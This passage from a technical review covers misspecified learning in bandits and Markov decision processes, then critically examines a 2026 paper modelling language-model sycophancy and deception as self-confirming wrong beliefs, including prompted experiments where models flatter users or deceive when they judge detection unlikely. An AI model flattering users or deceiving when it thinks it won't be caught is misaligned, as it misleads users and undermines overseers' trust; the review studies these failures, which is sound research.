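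- The agent believes, rightly or wrongly, that the current state doesn't matter, as the shop does.
- The best-fitting hypotheses agree about every action in every state.
- The agent keeps reaching every state, and the way it intends to act in each state also converges.

A repeated version of the investor's problem meets none of these conditions.

Finding the equilibria of a large process is also difficult. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Han, 2026) combines two calculations. One uses linear programming to find the best policy under a given hypothesis, and the other finds the hypothesis that best fits the data this policy would produce. An equilibrium must solve both. The search can be unstable because a tiny change in the hypothesis may make a different action optimal. Zhu and Han therefore add a small reward for randomness, which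 gives each hypothesis a single best policy that changes smoothly with the hypothesis. The resulting solutions approximate ordinary equilibria. Zhu and Han also propose an algorithm that learns during the process by treating each hypothesis as an arm of a bandit problem and gradually discarding implausible ones. In their numerical experiments, it found the best-fitting hypothesis and its average regret shrank over time.

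### Players who suspect their own models

The buyer never doubts its model. Formenti studies games between players who doubt theirs and see only part of what their opponents did. Each player has a set of models but treats them as approximations. The player evaluates an action by how badly it could turn out under probabilities that differ from a model's, with a penalty that grows with their distance from the model. In the corresponding equilibrium, each player's action is optimal by this standard for a set of models consistent with the player's observations.

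This kind of caution would not help the agent that thinks the risky arm succeeds at most 40 per cent of the time, because it guards against a model that is too optimistic and this agent's model is too pessimistic. Suppose the agent is certain that the success rate is 0.4 and uses the KL divergence as the penalty. It then values the risky arm at the minimum of q + KL(q‖0.4) over all success rates q, which is about 0.29. It still values the safe arm at 0.5, so it has even less reason to try the risky one.

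Caution can also rule out equilibria that ordinary players would accept. A Nash equilibrium in which players randomize is always self-confirming in the standard theory, but not always in Formenti's. Two actions with the same expected payoff may differ in how much a player would lose if the model were wrong, and a cautious player then has a reason to stop randomizing. Formenti also proves that better feedback never adds equilibrium actions, since it lets players refute more of their models. Greater caution has a consistent effect only if players observe their own payoffs and the penalties meet a further condition.

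## A bandit algorithm that assumes linear rewards

The buyer in the previous section settles on an offer that earns 11 per cent less than the best one, and loses the same amount in every later period. Researchers study how such losses add up in bandit problems, where an agent chooses one of several arms in each round and sees only the reward from that arm. The agent's regret after T rounds is the sum, over those rounds, of the difference between the best arm's mean reward and the mean reward of the arm it chose. The average loss per round goes to zero if regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than T, but not if regret grows in proportion to T.

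Suppose there are two arms. The first has a feature of 1 and pays 0.6 on average, and the second has a feature of 2 and pays 0.5. The agent assumes that the average reward is θ times the feature, for some unknown θ, with normal noise. If it chooses the second arm in a share s of rounds, the best-fitting value is

θ = (0.6 + 0.4s)/(1 + 3s).

The fitted θ is 0.6 if the agent always chooses the first arm, 0.25 if it always chooses the second, and positive for any mix of the two. With any positive θ, the model predicts twice as much reward from the second arm as from the first. So the agent ends up choosing the second arm and loses 0.1 per round forever compared with choosing the first.

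The agent's belief is self-confirming, because with θ = 0.25 it expects a reward of 0.5 from the second arm and gets it. It expects 0.25 from the first arm. If it were forced to try that arm, it would raise θ and expect even more from the second. Its log-loss regret stays low throughout, since no other θ predicts the rewards better.

An agent that ignored the features and kept a separate average for each arm would soon find the better one. But this takes too long if there are a million arms and only ten thousand rounds. Features let the agent learn about arms it has never tried, which is why people use linear models even when they doubt that rewards are linear.

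### Measuring the distance from linearity

In general, each arm has d features, and the agent assumes that the average reward is a weighted sum of them. For any choice of weights, there is some arm whose reward the linear function gets most wrong. The uniform misspecification error, ε, is the size of this worst error under the weights that make it smallest. In the two-arm example, θ = 0.367 misses both rewards by 0.233, and every other value misses one of them by more, so ε is 0.233. (One could also treat all the rewards within ε of a linear function as a single hypothesis, which is a simple case of the credal sets used in infra-Bayesianism.)

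An agent that knew these weights and relied on them would lose at most 2ε a round, which would happen if it overrated the arm it chose by ε and underrated the best arm by ε. It can lose much more if it has to learn the weights from rewards.

### One arm that breaks the pattern

An algorithm designed for linear rewards can have regret of order d√T when the rewards are linear, however many arms there are. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) proves that any algorithm with this guarantee has regret proportional to T on some problem in which only one arm deviates from linearity.

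The proof relies on the fact that such an algorithm rarely tries bad arms. Suppose there are a million rounds, one arm gives a reward of 0.5, a thousand others give 0, and a linear function fits all these rewards. Suppose the algorithm's guarantee also limits its regret to 5,000. Each choice of a bad arm adds 0.5 to the regret, so the algorithm can choose bad arms at most 10,000 times on average. At least one of the thousand bad arms therefore gets ten tries or fewer on average.

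If we change only that arm so that it pays 1, the algorithm can detect the change only by trying the arm. If the rewards are noisy, there is a fixed probability that the few rewards it gets look like those of the old arm, in which case it continues as before and loses 0.5 in almost every round. More rounds don't help if the number of arms grows in proportion to √T, because the guarantee also grows in proportion to √T and still allows only about ten tries per arm.

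An algorithm that ignores the features can avoid this. The best known is UCB (upper confidence bound), which estimates each arm separately and chooses the one with the highest plausible reward. With N arms, its regret is of order √(NT), or about 32,000 in this example. That is sublinear even when N grows like √T, but it is far above 5,000. An algorithm must accept higher regret on truly linear problems to keep its regret sublinear on the others.

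Ghosh and colleagues propose testing for linearity first. Their algorithm fits a linear function to d arms and checks its prediction for one more. If the prediction fails, the algorithm switches to UCB. In the two-arm example, a linear fit to the first arm's reward of 0.6 predicts 1.2 for the second, which a few tries would refute. If only one arm among thousands deviates from linearity, the test will probably not include that arm and so will miss the deviation. The algorithm was also run on Yahoo search data grouped into 500 arms with 50 features each. The average reward was 1.13, and a linear fit was off by 0.15 on average and by up to 0.67. With 70 tries for each of 51 arms, the algorithm correctly switched to UCB. With only ten tries each, it kept the linear method and had high regret.

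They also use two arms with features 1 and 2 to show that the arm a linear agent starts with can determine which one it settles on. Suppose the arms pay −0.2 and 0.1. If the agent spends enough early rounds on the first arm, it estimates θ at −0.2, predicts that the second arm pays −0.4, and keeps choosing the first. If it starts with the second arm, it estimates θ at 0.05 and keeps choosing that arm, which is the better one.

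### Why the error grows with the number of features

If every arm is within ε of linear, the agent can limit the damage. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, give an algorithm whose regret is at most of order

d√T + ε√d · T,

leaving out logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of learning the weights, and the second is the cost of misspecification. The algorithm works in phases, each twice as long as the last. In each phase it tries a small set of arms that are informative about the rest, fits a linear function by least squares, and drops the arms whose predicted reward is clearly below the highest.

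The factor √d comes from extrapolation. Suppose that d is 100 and that, for each feature, there is an arm with that feature equal to 1 and all others equal to 0. The agent can learn each weight from the corresponding arm. If the reward of each of these arms is higher than the linear function's value by ε = 0.01, the agent overestimates every weight by 0.01. Now consider an arm whose 100 features all equal 0.1. Its predicted reward is too high by 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1, which is ten times ε, or √d × ε.

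The error never has to be much larger than this. A 1960 theorem by Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz implies that the agent can always divide its tries so that errors of ε in the arms it tries cause an error of at most ε√d in its prediction for any other arm. If it accepts a limit of ε√(2d) instead, it needs to try only about 630 different arms when d is 100, even if there are millions.

Ordinary regression doesn't have this problem. With n observations, the average squared error is of order d/n + ε², because the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones and large errors must be rare among them. A bandit agent instead looks for the arm with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to pick arms that its model overrates.

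The errors become larger still when actions also change the agent's situation, as in the Markov decision processes of the previous section. Lattimore and colleagues study an agent that can practise on a simulator and whose features predict total future reward to within ε. The policy it learns may fall short by about ε√d/(1 − δ)², where δ is the weight on the next period's reward. If δ is 0.9, the factor 1/(1 − δ)² multiplies the error by 100. They believe this factor cannot be improved.

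### A needle among a million arms

When there are enough arms, no algorithm can avoid the factor √d, apart from logarithmic terms. The overlap of two arms is the sum of the products of their matching features, with the features scaled so that each arm's overlap with itself is 1. The proof uses the fact that, although at most d arms can have zero overlap with one another, far more can have a small overlap when d is large. With 1,001 features, a million arms can all have overlaps with one another between −0.33 and 0.33.

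If the weights are 0.03 times the features of one of these arms, the linear function gives 0.03 for that arm and between −0.01 and 0.01 for every other arm. So if that arm's reward is 0.03 and all the others' are zero, the rewards are within ε = 0.01 of linear. The same is true for any of the million arms, so the features don't help the agent find the one with the reward, and it has to try them one by one. After 100,000 rounds it has at most a 10 per cent chance of having tried the right arm, and until then it loses 0.03 a round, three times ε.

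In general, the agent in this construction loses ε√((d − 1)/(8 ln N)) per round until it has tried about half of the N arms. N must therefore be large compared with the number of rounds, but not so large that ln N is comparable to d. The second condition is seldom restrictive in practice, because N can grow exponentially with d.

The next table compares the terms for 25 features, an ε of 0.01 and 10,000 arms. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the pattern matters.

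| Rounds | Learning the weights, d√T | Misspecification, ε√d · T | Total for the linear agent | Ignoring the features, √(NT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 500 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 250,000 | 5,000,000 | 5,250,000 | 1,000,000 |

Misspecification accounts for most of the loss after 250,000 rounds, and after about 2.25 million the agent would do better to ignore the features. Both figures come from upper bounds on the loss. For 25 features and 10,000 arms, the needle construction guarantees a loss of only about 0.006 a round, compared with 0.05 in the table, so the linear agent may do considerably better than the table suggests.

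A third possibility is a richer linear model. If 100 features reduced ε to 0.001, the totals would be about 10,000, 110,000 and 2 million. The richer model is worse at first and better later. In *Parallelizing Contextual Bandits*, Chan, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) draw the same conclusion for laboratories that test many candidates, such as new proteins, at once. They find that misspecification adds a loss of ε√d per trial for several standard algorithms, and they recommend more flexible features when the number of trials is large.

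### A small error that causes a large loss

The phased algorithm assumes that the same arms are available in every round. In a contextual bandit, the available arms change between rounds, as when a website has a different visitor each time. The standard method for this case is LinUCB, which keeps a set of weights that are plausible given the data and chooses the arm with the highest predicted reward under any of them. Its central estimate of the weights is the posterior mean of a Bayesian agent with a normal prior and normal noise, though LinUCB isn't a Bayesian agent. LinUCB calculates the plausible set as if the linear model were true.

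Lattimore and colleagues show that an agent that assumes linear rewards can fail badly when the rewards are only approximately linear. Suppose the true weights are 0.5 and −0.5. In each round of the first half, the agent has only one arm available, with features alternating between (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01). Under the linear function, these arms would pay 0.005 and −0.005. They actually pay −0.005 and 0.005, which is within the allowed error of ε = 0.01. The agent concludes that the weights are −0.5 and 0.5.

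In the second half, the algorithm can choose between an arm with features (2, 1), which gives a reward of 0.5, and one with features (0, 0), which gives no reward. It predicts a reward of −0.5 from the first, so once its plausible set is narrow enough, it always chooses the second. It then loses 0.5 per round, which is fifty times ε. A smaller ε would not reduce the loss if the first half were long enough, because the early features would shrink too.

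To fix this, the agent can raise each arm's estimated upper limit by the amount that errors of size ε in past rewards could have shifted its prediction. This returns LinUCB's regret to order d√T + ε√d · T, ignoring logarithmic factors, but the agent has to know ε.

### When a wrong linear model does no lasting harm

Suppose the two arms at the start gave rewards of 0.3 and 0.5 instead of 0.6 and 0.5. The agent's model would still be wrong, since the first arm implies a θ of 0.3 and the second a θ of 0.25. But the agent would choose the second arm and lose no reward. A wrong model is harmless if it ranks the best arm first, and under some conditions an agent can rely on this.

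One is that ε is small compared with the gap Δ between the best arm and the second best. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, prove that if ε is below about Δ/√d, regret can stay below a limit of order d²/Δ with high probability, however many rounds there are. Their algorithm learns only from rounds in which the chosen arm's reward was still uncertain. There are only finitely many of these rounds, so the bias from misspecification cannot keep accumulating. In all other rounds, the estimates are accurate enough to keep the loss below Δ. Choosing any arm except the best loses at least Δ, so the loss in those rounds must be zero.

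They show that the agent cannot learn efficiently above roughly the same threshold. The needle problem is an example, with a gap of 0.03 when ε√d is 0.32. The guarantee is much narrower than the threshold suggests. With 25 features, a gap of 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the constants in the theorem require ε to be below about 0.0002.

Another condition allows large errors, but only for bad arms. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, call a linear function a ρ-gap-adjusted approximation if its error for each arm is at most ρ times that arm's shortfall from the best, for some ρ below 1. The function must therefore be exact for the best arm. In the harmless example, θ = 0.25 is exact for the second arm and has an error of 0.05 for the first, which is 0.2 worse, so the condition holds with ρ = 0.25. In the original example, only θ = 0.6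 is exact for the best arm, and it overestimates another arm by 0.7 when that arm is only 0.1 worse. The error is 7 times the shortfall, so the condition fails.

Under this condition, ordinary LinUCB has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, if ρ is small enough. Liu and colleagues argue that the limit on ρ shrinks very slowly as T grows, since 1/√(ln T) is still 0.19 for a trillion rounds. But the full condition also divides by 8d, so with d = 25 features and their other constants set to 1, ρ must be below about 0.001 for that many rounds.

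*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) removes the dependence on T with a version of the phased algorithm. This requires ρ to be at most 1/(16√d), which is 0.0125 for 25 features. If all the arms left after some phase are within r of the best, their errors are at most ρr, and extrapolation multiplies this by at most √(2d), giving about 0.09r. That is small enough for the next phase to eliminate the worst of the remaining arms, which reduces both r and the errors. The condition on ρ is sufficient but not necessary, since the harmless two-arm example violates it.

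Measuring the error on average helps less, because the average can be small even if the model is always wrong about the arm that matters. Suppose a linear model is exactly right for 99 visitors out of 100 and off by 0.5 for the other. Its uniform error is 0.5, but the square root of its average squared error is 0.05. Foster and colleagues in 2020 and Krishnamurthy and colleagues in 2021 used such averages for contextual bandits. Liu and colleagues point out that the resulting bounds are tighter but still grow in proportion to T.

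### When the agent does not know the size of its error

To know ε, an agent would already have to know a good deal about its own mistakes. The repaired LinUCB can again rule out the right weights if its value for ε is too low, and it explores more than necessary if the value is too high.

The phased algorithm of Lattimore and colleagues doesn't use ε, which increases its regret bound by only a logarithmic factor. It may drop the best arm at the end of a phase, but it always keeps one that is worse by at most about ε√d. These losses can add up over the phases, whose number grows like ln T. If ε were known, the algorithm could use a wider margin for dropping arms, so that the best one would almost certainly survive.

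For contextual problems, they knew of no algorithm that achieved this without being given ε. *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) reports that two groups found one soon afterwards. Both used a master algorithm that combines several simpler ones.

The 2025 algorithm of Liu and colleagues likewise takes no estimate of ρ as an input, so the agent doesn't need to know how wrong its model is. If the best arm beats every other arm by a fixed gap, the algorithm's regret grows only like ln T. The condition on ρ still has to hold, though, and the agent cannot check that it does, because a single untried arm could violate it, as the needle problem shows.

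Not knowing ε matters more if the agent has to stop and vouch for its answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits*, study how to find every arm within a chosen tolerance of the best, such as all the promising compounds in a drug library. They extend their bounds on the number of trials to misspecified models and examine how knowing the error in advance changes those bounds. An agent that doesn't know how far its predictions may be off can't be sure whether an arm near the edge of the tolerance belongs on the list.

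### What a wrong prior costs

All these agents have the wrong likelihood, since no value of θ or of the weights describes the rewards. Thompson sampling, whose long-run beliefs came up in the previous section, doesn't solve the problem. In the original two-arm example, nearly every θ it draws from the posterior is positive, so it also chooses the second arm. The prior makes no difference in the long run if it includes positive values. (A prior that allowed only negative values would lead the agent to the better arm by accident.)

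An agent with the right likelihood can still have the wrong prior. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, consider an agent that faces many short problems, each drawn from a true distribution P, while it uses another distribution P′ as its prior. They prove that Thompson sampling with the wrong prior earns at most

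2H² · TV · B

less on average than with the right one. H is the number of rounds in each problem, and B is the largest possible difference in average reward between two arms. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P′ give to any event.

Suppose a news site recommends ten articles to each new visitor and counts the clicks. If its prior over visitors' tastes is within 0.001 of the truth, it loses at most 2 × 10² × 0.001 = 0.2 clicks per visitor. With a hundred recommendations, the bound rises to 20 clicks. The bound grows with the square of the number of recommendations because the wrong prior can change any of them, and each change can affect the rewards from all later ones. Simchowitz and colleagues show that, for the worst priors, the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

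The bound is too pessimistic to be useful for long problems, since it exceeds the total possible reward once TV is above 1/(2H). A grain of truth then matters more, because if the agent keeps collecting data, they can eventually correct the rest of the prior.

The bound also applies when P′ excludes environments that are possible under P, as long as they are rare. If the site's prior excludes the tastes of one visitor in a thousand and is otherwise right, the site may serve that visitor badly in every round, but the average loss is small. The bound doesn't help an agent that faces a single environment outside its class, because the two distributions then have no environment in common, so TV is 1 and the bound exceeds the most the agent could lose.

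Thompson sampling is stable in this way because a small change in the posterior makes only a small change in the probability of each action. Some Bayesian methods lack this property. Simchowitz and colleagues mention an agent that always chooses a particular arm if its prior gives any weight to that arm being the best, so an arbitrarily small change in the prior can reverse its behaviour. Methods that draw several hypotheses and choose the arm that looks best under any of them fall between the two, and their worst-case sensitivity grows with the number of draws.

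### Smooth rewards instead of linear ones

Many bandit problems have a continuous range of actions, such as the settings of a machine, and the agent assumes only that similar actions give similar rewards. It can express this assumption with a Gaussian process, a prior over functions under which the rewards of any finite set of actions are jointly normal. A function called the kernel determines how closely the rewards of two actions are related.

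Bogunovic and Krause suppose that the true reward function is within ε of some function whose roughness, as measured by the kernel, is at most B. Their first algorithm has regret of order

B√(γT) + γ√T + ε√γ · T,

where γ is the most information that T observations can give about a function drawn from the prior. It plays the part that d plays for linear rewards. For common kernels γ keeps growing with T, though more slowly, so the bound on the loss per round from misspecification also creeps upwards. They prove that some regret of order εT is unavoidable in general. For example, the reward function could have a bump of height ε that is too narrow for the agent to find.

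The algorithm widens the agent's confidence intervals. After t tries of the same action, the posterior standard deviation is about √(λ/t), where λ is the noise variance the agent assumes. An ordinary interval therefore narrows around a value that may be wrong by ε. Bogunovic and Krause add ε√(t/λ) standard deviations to each side, so the interval always extends at least about ε from its centre. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 1, this adds one standard deviation to each side after 10,000 tries and ten after a million.

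This first algorithm needs ε as an input, but their second achieves the same regret up to logarithmic factors without it. The second algorithm repeatedly tries the action whose estimated reward is most uncertain and eliminates poor actions in phases, much like the algorithm for linear rewards.

For many kernels, the class contains a function within any chosen ε of any continuous reward function, provided that B is large enough. An agent can therefore make its misspecification error arbitrarily small by increasing B, which allows rougher functions, but this also increases the first term of the bound.

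## Language-model agents that misread their feedback

The designers of the bandit algorithms in the previous section chose to assume linear rewards, but nobody has written down what a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, assumes about its feedback. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose that language models make one particular mistake about their feedback. They argue that this mistake explains sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, and some confident falsehoods and deception.

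The setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers reward a model when human raters, or a second model trained to imitate them, approve of its answers.

### One number for two approval rates

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the agent can either give an honest answer that corrects it or a flattering one that agrees. Users approve of honest answers 80 per cent of the time and flattering ones 60 per cent. The agent wants approval but doesn't know these rates. Each of its hypotheses is a number θ between 0 and 1, under which flattering answers win approval with probability θ and honest ones with probability 1 − θ. The agent therefore can't believe that users usually approve of both kinds of answer.

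Under any such hypothesis, approval of a flattering answer has probability θ, and so does disapproval of an honest one. The agent treats both as the same evidence that flattery pays, and it treats the other two outcomes as evidence that honesty pays. It is in effect estimating the bias of a coin, so the best-fitting θ is the long-run share of outcomes that favour flattery. If a share s of its answers are flattering,

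θ = 0.6s + (1 − 0.8)(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.4s.

The agent prefers flattery when θ is above one half, which happens when s is above 75 per cent.

If the agent always answers honestly, θ is 0.2, and it gets approval 80 per cent of the time, as it expects. If it always flatters, θ is 0.6, and it gets approval 60 per cent of the time, again as it expects, but it believes that honest answers would succeed only 40 per cent of the time. Both beliefs are self-confirming, but the agent gets 0.2 fewer approvals per answer on average when it flatters.

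Early luck determines which one prevails. An agent that has no initial preference and breaks ties at random has about a 23 per cent chance of ending up flattering forever. If it starts with 100 flattering answers, 60 of which won approval, it has about a 0.03 per cent chance of ever returning to a tie.

Xu and colleagues compare this agent with one that already knows both rates and so always answers honestly. An agent that had to estimate the two rates separately could also get stuck, like the earlier agent that never tried the risky option, but a few trials would correct it. The misspecified agent needs far more trials, because θ is still 0.56 when it answers honestly one time in ten.

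Using a single number doesn't cause the problem by itself. If every hypothesis made the two rates add up to 1.4 instead of 1, the class would contain the truth, and the agent would learn to be honest even from its own flattering answers. The rates do add up to 1 when raters see a flattering and an honest answer side by side and must pick one. The assumption fails when they judge each answer separately, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

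### The four regions

The outcome depends on whether each approval rate is above or below one half:

- If only honest answers have a rate above one half, the agent becomes honest.
- If only flattering answers do, it becomes a flatterer.
- If both do, it can settle on either.
- If neither does, whichever answer it gives makes the other look better, so it keeps switching.

Honesty is therefore the only possible outcome in a quarter of all combinations of rates, compared with half for an agent that knows the rates. Xu and colleagues apply the same model to hallucination, replacing flattery with fluent falsehoods and honesty with accurate statements.

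In the last region, the agent has a mixed equilibrium, like the seller who switched between two prices. The paper describes this region as a cycle without an equilibrium because it counts only equilibria with a single action. With approval rates of 0.2 for flattery and 0.4 for honesty, the agent flatters a quarter of the time in the long run.

The misspecification matters most where honesty earns more approval but the agent can still keep flattering. If raters prefer flattery, as Xu and colleagues think they often do, even an agent with a perfect model of them would flatter them.

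### A limit on how risky deception can seem

In the second model, the agent chooses between an honest action worth 10 and a deceptive one worth 100 if it succeeds and −100 if someone detects it. Deception has the higher expected value if the probability of detection is below 0.45. The true probability is higher, but the agent considers only a limited range of probabilities.

If every detection rate the agent considers possible is below 0.45, it always deceives. Suppose the highest rate it considers is 0.1 and the true rate is 0.9. Its belief settles at 0.1, so it expects to gain 80 per attempt but loses 80 on average. This belief is not self-confirming, because nine or more detections in ten attempts would have a probability of about one in a hundred million at a rate of 0.1, yet that many occur most of the time. Like the seller, the agent keeps its model anyway.

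If the whole range is above 0.45, the agent never deceives, whatever the truth.

If the range includes values on both sides of 0.45, such as 0.1 to 0.6, honesty is an equilibrium, but deception is still Berk–Nash rationalizable. Xu and colleagues call this brittle alignment. The danger is smaller than this term suggests for a Bayesian agent that maximizes its immediate payoff, because the data from its deceptions eventually push its estimate of the risk above 0.45. It then stops deceiving, learns nothing more about the risk, and stays honest.

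Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should shape what a model can believe, as well as choose what to reward. They suggest training data with more examples of failure, a separate risk-assessing module that cannot report a low risk, or removing the circuits that represent low risk. But the threshold of 0.45 depends on the payoffs. If successful deception were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would rise to 0.9, and an agent that never put the risk below 0.5 could still deceive.

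### The experiments

Xu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano without training them. They put the history of actions and rewards in the prompt and relied on in-context learning, a language model's ability to adapt to examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

In the first experiment, a user stated a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose "AGREE" or "CORRECT". Xu and colleagues instructed the model to maximize a "User Satisfaction Score" of 0 or 1 and to look at the history to see what gets rewarded. They tested a 10 by 10 grid of reward rates for the two actions. For each combination, they ran 50 steps with ten random seeds, showing the model only its ten most recent observations. They measured how often the model agreed with the user and how often it switched actions in the last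 ten steps.

The results broadly matched the four regions. When only honesty had a high reward rate, the median rate of agreement was near zero for all six models. It was close to 100 per cent when only agreement had a high reward rate. When both rates were high, results varied widely, and some runs stayed with agreement. Switching was most common when both rates were low.

The second experiment used the payoffs of the deception model and tested eleven detection rates from 0 to 1. Models given an "overconfident" prompt deceived almost every time, even when detection was certain, while models given a "pessimistic" prompt almost never did, even when detection was impossible. Models given a "conflicted" prompt deceived less as the detection rate rose, but often continued to deceive at rates above 0.45.

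This is weak evidence for the theory, because the prompts dictated the beliefs. The overconfident prompt told the model to put the risk below 10 per cent and rarely update, even after failures. The pessimistic one told it to put the risk above 90 per cent, and the conflicted one told it to use the observed frequency, limited to between 10 and 60 per cent. The experiment therefore mainly measured whether the models follow instructions. The continued deception in the third condition may also come from the short history, since the prompt no longer contains any failures after ten honest steps.

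### Would a simpler rule give the same pattern?

The first experiment didn't dictate beliefs in this way, but its results could have other explanations. For example, win-stay lose-shift is a simple rule that could produce similar results without any beliefs about approval rates. An agent following it repeats an action after a reward and switches after a failure. The table shows the rule's long-run behaviour at the middle of each region.

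| Reward rate for agreeing, correcting | Share of agreement under the rule | Steps with a switch under the rule | What the language models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.75 | 25% | 38% | Almost always corrected |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 75% | 38% | Almost always agreed |
| 0.75, 0.75 | 50% | 25% | Varied widely |
| 0.25, 0.25 | 50% | 75% | Switched most often |

The rule gets the direction right in every region, including the frequent switching when both rates are low. It can also produce behaviour that looks like lock-in. If both actions had a reward rate of 0.95, 63 per cent of runs would show no switch in the last ten steps. But in the first two regions it predicts more switching than the language models showed.

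An agent that keeps a separate average for each action fits better. Suppose it remembers only the last ten observations and assumes a success rate of one half for any action not among them. It tends to stay with any action that succeeds more than half the time and to leave any that doesn't, which gives the same four regions. This agent's hypothesis class contains the true environment, and it gets stuck only because it forgets. The experiment therefore can't show whether an agent gets stuck because of a wrong model or a short memory.

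Xu and colleagues recorded only choices, not estimates of success. A more direct test would be to show a language model a history of honest answers that mostly failed and ask it how likely a flattering answer is to succeed. If honest answers won approval 20 per cent of the time, Xu and colleagues' agent would estimate 80 per cent for a flattering one, while an agent that estimates the two rates separately would have no evidence about flattering answers.

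Other experiments give some support to the simpler explanations. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) gave GPT-4o mini, one of the six models, repeated choices between two options and showed it both payoffs. When each prompt included the full history, 82 per cent of its choices went to the option that had just paid more, 71 per cent matched win-stay lose-shift, and 61 per cent went to the option with the higher average so far. In a chat format, 88 per cent matched win-stay lose-shift.

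In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-4 and a small Qwen model repeatedly delegate arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, with success rates of 60 and 50 per cent. Over 50 rounds, the models typically committed early to one helper, often the worse one, and stayed with it. The prompt listed each helper's record separately, so there is little reason to suspect that a one-number model caused this lock-in. Choi and colleagues prove that always choosing the helper with the higher average so far can cause the same failure.

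The switching may not extend to other tasks either. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) asked DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 to choose between two planets that each yielded gold 25 per cent of the time. Win-stay lose-shift would predict frequent switching, as would Xu and colleagues' model. With the least random settings, the models switched after only 3 to 9 per cent of failures, and in at least 90 per cent of runs they chose one planet at least 80 per cent of the time. These models saw their whole history, while those in Xu and colleagues' study saw only the last ten steps. Wang and colleagues also told the models that they could learn from earlier visits, while Xu and colleagues told theirs that they must look at what gets rewarded. Either difference may explain part of the contrast.

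### From prompts to training

Even a perfect match in the first experiment would not show that sycophancy arises this way in RLHF, because RLHF changes a model's weights and the experiment changed only its prompt. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that a trained model can make Bayesian-looking predictions even if its training was not a Bayesian update over its weights.

The difference matters for the 75 per cent threshold. A basic policy-gradient method, a common kind of reinforcement learning, makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. If the approval rate is 0.8 for honest answers and 0.6 for flattering ones, this method makes a model more honest on average, however often it currently flatters, as long as it sometimes answers honestly. The effect is weak when honest answers are rare, and at 99 per cent flattery it is about 4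 per cent as strong as at an even split. A model could therefore remain sycophantic for a long time without any wrong belief about its raters.

Training can also change how a model explores. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that language models trained by reinforcement learning on bandit problems had lower regret than before but were more likely to abandon the best arm for good.

Some evidence suggests that sycophancy doesn't need feedback within the prompt. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that a user's stated opinion enters the model's processing early and biases the answer the model then retrieves. When the user only asks "Are you sure?", different components suppress the model's original correct answer.

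The assumption that language models can't separate honesty from agreement also looks doubtful. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of several models as they agreed with true and false claims about arithmetic and simple facts. In the early layers, the two kinds of agreement had a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. By layer 25, this had fallen to 0.07. They could also strengthen or weaken one kind with little effect on the other. A model therefore has the means to tell the two apart, though it might still expect the wrong approval rates for them.

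### How Bayesian language models are

Xu and colleagues justify their use of prompts by citing theoretical work that treats in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) also takes this view. The experimental evidence is mixed.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave language models sequences of flips from biased coins. The models' forecasts broadly followed Bayes' rule, and most of the error came from poor priors. The flips also affected the forecasts more than explicit instructions about the coin's bias did, whereas the overconfident models in the deception experiment ignored failures.

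In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. They tested whether the models' forecasts form a martingale under the models' own probabilities, as a Bayesian's must if the order of the data doesn't matter, and found that the forecasts did not. Even a misspecified Bayesian would pass this test, so a wrong prior alone can't explain the failure.

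How well a language model follows Bayes' rule also depends on the model and its tools. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found that language models generally violated the rule when they answered without reasoning first. Reasoning models calculated exact posteriors for an invented protein-classification task and remained accurate over more than ten observations. With code, they also came close to the correct posteriors in versions of the task that have no exact formula. But Filbry and colleagues supplied the hypotheses for that task, whereas Xu and colleagues' theory depends on which hypotheses a model uses when nobody supplies them.

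Training can also make a model more Bayesian. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), a model recommends one of three flights after seeing a user's earlier choices. An untuned model with 9 billion parameters matched an ideal Bayesian's recommendation about a third of the time, no better than chance. It matched 69 per cent of the time after training on the user's true choices, and 84 per cent after training on the ideal Bayesian's recommendations.

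No one appears to have published a replication of Xu and colleagues' experiments, and the six models they tested are no longer the leading ones. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), which studies language models' beliefs and how much weight they give to evidence, already includes GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. Models that reason and run code might well notice that honesty and flattery both usually win approval.

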